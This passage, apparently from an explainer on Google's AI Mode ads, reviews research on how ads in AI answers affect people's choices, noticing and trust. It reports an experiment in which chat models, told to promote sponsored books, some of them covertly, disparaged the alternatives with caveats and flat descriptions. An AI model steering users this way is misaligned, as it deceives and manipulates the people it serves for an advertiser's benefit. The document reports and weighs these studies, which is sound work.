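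Search probably played a substantial part. Search revenue missed expectations by about $1.6 billion, while Alphabet's total revenue missed by $0.4 billion, so the company's other businesses together did better than analysts had expected. Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, doubled its revenue. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the Associated Press that, with the market worried about AI eating into Google's main business, "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating."

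Slower Search growth and higher spending are also worse in combination. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion in operating income, about $12 billion less than Alphabet spent on property and equipment. An investor who might have accepted either problem alone could reasonably have sold because of both. The share price can't show how much of the drop was due to AI Mode, because all of this news came out within a few hours and the shares had already fallen more than 10% that evening.

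After the fall, another report led to speculation that Google was retreating from AI Mode. On October 30, a user, Len Raleigh, posted that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google's search bar in a private browsing window. Raleigh called it "just a test" and still had AI Mode in other sessions. Schwartz could not reproduce the change, and Google didn't explain it. Google often tests where to put the button, and a single sighting is very weak evidence of a change in strategy, especially in the week when Google announced ads in AI Mode for ten more countries.

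## Experiments and surveys on ads in AI answers

How much Google can earn from AI Mode depends partly on how people react to the ads. People may not notice the ads, may trust the answers less, or may buy different things. Researchers outside Google have run experiments on all three reactions, though apparently never in AI Mode itself, and mostly with a different kind of ad from the ones testers have seen there.

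### Woven-in ads and separate units

Suppose the air purifier company in Delhi wants to reach the person with the dusty flat. With a woven-in ad, the model recommends the company's purifier as part of its advice, whereas a separate unit shows the purifier in a labeled box beside or below the model's usual advice. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction and uses the term "generative advertisements" for answers that a model writes from material containing commercial incentives.

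An early study, *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023), examined whether language models could and should write native ads, which look like the content around them, into conversational search answers. Companies have mostly avoided such ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) covers the official documentation for ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot, among others, and describes companies as cautiously converging on clearly labeled sponsored units.

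The ads that Schwartz saw on November 6 were separate from the answer. Some of Google's other formats are harder to classify. Highlighted Answers puts a sponsored entry among the model's recommendations, and the headphone ad that Clark found in August came with bullet points written by the model. Research on ads woven into the text of an answer is more relevant to those formats than to a row of product cards at the end.

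### Effects on what people choose

In the largest experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book, which they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others chatted with one of five leading AI models, which showed its suggestions in a carousel. The researchers randomly designated one book in five as sponsored and promoted those books differently in each of five groups of about 400 people.

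| Interface | Treatment of sponsored books | "Sponsored" label | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed first | No | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat | Listed first, neutral description | No | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat | Model tries to persuade | No | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat | Model tries to persuade | Yes, plus a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat | Model tries to persuade without being noticed | No | 40.7% | 9.5% |

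Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When the model described every book neutrally, the share of people choosing a sponsored book differed by only 4.4 percentage points between search and chat, which could easily be chance. When the model tried to persuade people, the share more than doubled.

The models did this largely by making the alternatives sound worse. In the group with open persuasion and no label, they added caveats or warnings to ordinary books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues found that caveats about the alternatives were the strongest predictor of someone choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation,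 but it is consistent with the large difference between the persuasion groups and the neutral one.

That mechanism shouldn't apply to separate ad units. A model can disparage a sponsor's competitors only if it has the sponsor's name when it writes the answer. Marvin says Google matches ads in AI Mode to the query and the response, which suggests that the answer is written first. In Schwartz's test, AI Mode recommended four phones that had no ads, which would be unlikely if the model favored advertisers.

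The group that saw sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, is a much closer match to Google's product cards. Its result suggests that separate ad units shift choices by a few percentage points, not by 40. Google's units might have a smaller effect because they are labeled and often come last. They might also have a larger one because Google picks ads to suit the question, whereas Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random.

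Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points. The drop was not statistically significant, and the standard errors are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The experiment can't isolate the label's effect, because the group that saw the label also saw the warning and took part in February 2026, a few weeks after the group without it. It does show that a label doesn't cancel out a persuasive sales pitch. No group saw labeled books with neutral descriptions, the combination closest to Google's ads, so the experiment didn't test how much a label matters there.

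The experiment also covered a single session and a cheap product. People may be harder to steer when they are spending $1,600 on a phone.

### Whether people notice

For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people in the United States use a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. A control group saw no ads. For everyone else, the chatbot worked relevant products into its replies. For about half of those people, each reply with an ad also had a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner.

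About half of the people who had the link said they hadn't noticed it. In each group with ads, at least two-thirds noticed products or brands in the replies, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw Marvel mentioned in a story the chatbot was writing and thought the mention was simply relevant.

This finding applies only weakly to Google's ads. Tang and colleagues put their link at the edge of a long reply, and it didn't mark which words were the ad. Google's label sits on a block of product cards with prices, which is much harder to miss. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (2025) offers some related evidence from ordinary search. It analyzed 2,776 results pages and found that display ads, which stand apart from the results, drew much more attention than earlier work had suggested. Ads styled like ordinary results got less attention. About 12% of searches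 ended with a click on a display ad, compared with about 5% for ads styled like results.

But people can look straight at an ad without recognizing it as one, especially when its heading sounds like advice, as "related products" did in Schwartz's test.

In the book experiment, the group that saw clear labels and a warning had a detection score of only 35.1%, but this may understate how many people noticed the labels. Salvi and colleagues first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Anyone who said no scored zero, and the rest scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored. A person who saw and understood the label but still thought the chatbot was fair would therefore score zero. The researchers suspect that many people registered the label but didn't connect it with the way the chatbot was arguing.

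The low score suggests that when a model writes the pitch, as Gemini does in the explainers Google announced in May, people may see the "Sponsored" label and still read the pitch as neutral. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of people would miss such a label in AI Mode.

### Trust in the answers

In the chatbot experiment, people rated replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. People who saw the "Sponsored" link found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. When Tang and colleagues then brought up advertising directly, participants in every group worried that ads inside replies would be manipulative.

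The higher ratings for unlabeled ads are probably the less reliable finding. The study used two models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, and split the participants into six groups of about 30, so a few unusually generous people could shift a group's average. The chatbot also added an ad whenever a reply was even remotely relevant to the product, and an average conversation contained almost eight.

A label on a separate ad unit would probably reduce trust less than a label on a reply with an ad woven into it. When a woven-in ad carries a "Sponsored" link, readers learn that someone paid to influence the advice. On a box below the answer, the word applies only to the box, and it might even reassure readers that nobody paid to influence the advice above. Neither experiment included a labeled box, so this reasoning is untested.

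Tang and colleagues also tested whether the instructions to advertise made the chatbot perform worse. Its scores fell by two or three points on a general knowledge test and a coding test, and barely changed on four others. Another AI model judged the replies without ads to be better in every category of a conversation test. These results should not apply to AI Mode if Google adds the ads afterward without changing the answer.

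Only seven people in the experiment clicked any link, but 27 of the 119 people who saw ads asked the chatbot about an advertised product, with questions such as "what is masterclass." This result probably does carry over to AI Mode, because asking is the easy way to follow up on an ad in a conversation. AI Mode users can ask about a product card, and Google could then show another ad under the reply. Click-through rates would not count the interest shown by these questions.

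Trust may also suffer later, when people find out about an ad they had missed. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take $1 instead, then revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points in the neutral chat group and a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels all along. They can't have been surprised that some books were sponsored, so they were probably reacting at least partly to being told that the experiment was about manipulation by AI. People may also hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a search engine, which would be bad for Google as it turns its search engine into a chatbot.

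### Where in the answer the ad goes

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment most directly relevant to Google's layout. It matched each of 258 conversations with AI models to a short ad, typically about 25 words, and tested four versions of the answer, with the ad before it, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions two at a time and picked one or declared a tie on each of six questions, including which ad they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. They made these comparisons once with a "Sponsored" marker on the ad and once without, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

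The researchers turned the judgments into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 means no particular preference.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

When ads were labeled, people who had a preference chose the ad after the answer over the ad late in the answer about 59% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.61, its score divided by the sum of both scores). Without a label, they chose the ad late in the answer about 56% of the time. It seems that an ad within the answer can pass as part of the text unless a label makes it an interruption.

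Labeled ads after the answer also scored highest for likely clicks, at 0.37. On this evidence, the position Google used for the phone and case ads is best for both users and advertisers, and the mid-answer ads Clark saw are a change for the worse.

This finding should transfer fairly well, even though Ai and colleagues inserted a sentence or two of text where Google shows a block of cards. Readers probably have this preference because they want their answer first, without a marked ad in the middle of it, and that reason applies at least as strongly to something as bulky as four product cards. The click result is less reliable because participants named the ad they would click if they had to click one, and the ad chosen most often could still get no clicks in real life. The study also had no version without an ad, so the scores rank the positions but don't show whether people would accept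 any of them.

The same paper also found problems with using AI models as stand-ins for users, a popular shortcut among researchers because companies keep their click data private. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), for instance, trains its measure of click intent on the reactions of simulated people. Ai and colleagues gave eight leading models the same comparisons as their human participants. When the two versions swapped places, the models gave contradictory answers 31% of the time on average. They also overstated the appeal of ads in the final position. Claude Opus 4.6 gave labeled ads after the answer a score of 0.85, compared with 0.36 from people.

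### When in the conversation the ad appears

No published experiment appears to vary the turn on which people see an ad, which is what makes multi-turn ads new. Ai and colleagues used some conversations with several turns, but they varied the ad's position within a single answer. They list longer interaction histories as a subject for future work.

*Ads in Conversations* (2024) models a platform deciding when to show an ad. Waiting gives the platform a better idea of what the user wants, so it can choose an ad that is more likely to be clicked, but fewer suitable advertisers then compete. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the platform in the model waits. In a second-price auction, where the runner-up's bid sets the price, the platform depends on having close competitors, so it shows an ad earlier, with a worse match. Google's pricing is closer to second-price, so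 the company may have a financial reason to advertise early in a conversation even if users would rather it waited. However, the model doesn't account for annoyance, and in Schwartz's conversation Google didn't have to choose between showing an ad early and waiting, because it showed ads on both of the first two turns.

*AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an advertising agent that judges whether an ad would help the user at a given point in a chat. In one example, a user asks which shade of concealer suits them. The correct decision is to show no ad, because the user wants advice rather than a shop, and the assistant can give that advice itself. By that standard, it is doubtful that four ads for cases belong after "does the duo need a case?", though someone who asks that may well buy one. The standard comes from guidelines the developers wrote, so it is an informed opinion about good timing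 and not a measurement of how users react.

A researcher could measure the effect of timing by adapting the holdout test to randomly assign people to see their first ad on the first, second or fourth turn. The assignment has to happen before the conversation starts because people who reach a fourth turn are already more engaged than people who leave after one. Until someone runs a test like this, Taylor's worry that early ads feel intrusive remains plausible but unproven.

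### What people say in surveys

Most surveys find that people dislike the idea of ads in AI answers. Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that 63% of Americans think ads would make them trust the results less, while 36% think ads would simplify their shopping. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 adults online on January 27 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, according to EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026). Ipsos asked the questions for its own regular tracking survey, and it also ran the AI Mode survey that Google cited in May.

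The 63% figure is a prediction by respondents, many of whom had probably never seen an ad in a chatbot, since OpenAI was only just turning to ads at the time. It's also unclear what kind of ad they pictured. Ipsos introduces the result by describing paid placement in ChatGPT's responses, which sounds like an ad woven into the answer, whereas Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* describes the question as being about ads in AI search results. People who imagined a chatbot paid to recommend products might feel differently about a labeled row of ads for phone cases.

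Trust in AI search was already low before ads became common. Gartner (2025) surveyed 377 American consumers in June and July 2025 and found that 53% distrusted AI search and summaries or lacked confidence in their reliability and impartiality. Low trust in AI Mode today would therefore not be evidence that ads had reduced trust.

The study with the smallest sample found the most opposition to ads. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people, which *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) calls exploratory, 31 rated ads in AI responses unacceptable and two rated them acceptable. Respondents worried most often about trust and objectivity, including hidden ads they wouldn't notice. Labeled ad units partly address that concern.

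Two surveys by firms that sell research to marketers are more favorable to ads. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* is based on 1,000 Americans who were already using AI assistants in May 2026, whom Zappi describes as early adopters. Forrester (the research firm, not the writer who analyzed Alphabet's search revenue) polled 409 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and did not weight the results to match those populations. Its *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes that the vast majority of consumers will accept some ads in exchange for free search, depending on how easy the ads are to ignore, how much people care about privacy and whether they believe the answers are still unbiased.

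Fortune (2026) cites a survey by Outward Intelligence in which 41% of American adults called AI ads intrusive and 33% said their view depended on how personalized the targeting was. The article combines the two groups and concludes that most responses depend on how companies deliver the ads, not on whether the ads exist. This conclusion goes further than the survey supports, because the people who called the ads intrusive did not say that better delivery would change their minds.

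### Words and behavior

In the book experiment, more than half of those who saw labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book, although the surveys suggest that labels would put people off. When Salvi and colleagues later told participants exactly what had happened, most of those who had kept their book kept it again. The chatbot experiment shows a similar gap between people's stated views and their reactions, since those who condemned ads in replies had often failed to notice them.

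The survey and experiment results are largely compatible, since someone can trust AI Mode a little less because of its ads and still buy an advertised product, especially a good one. The effects of lost trust would appear more slowly, as people checked AI Mode's advice elsewhere or took their questions to a competitor. Both experiments lasted less than an hour, and none of the studies followed anyone long enough to see those effects.

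Surveys also tend to ask about ads without mentioning what people would have to give up to avoid them. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, tested this trade-off in four experiments with 1,063 participants. Users of free AI services preferred a plan with ads and full features to a free plan with limited features. When the researchers added a single plan with ads, some paying subscribers also wanted to switch down to it. Participants were choosing between descriptions of plans rather than reacting to ads in real answers, but the results make it less likely that people who call the ads unacceptable would leave a free product because of them. AI Mode users don't get this choice, because the free answers come with ads.
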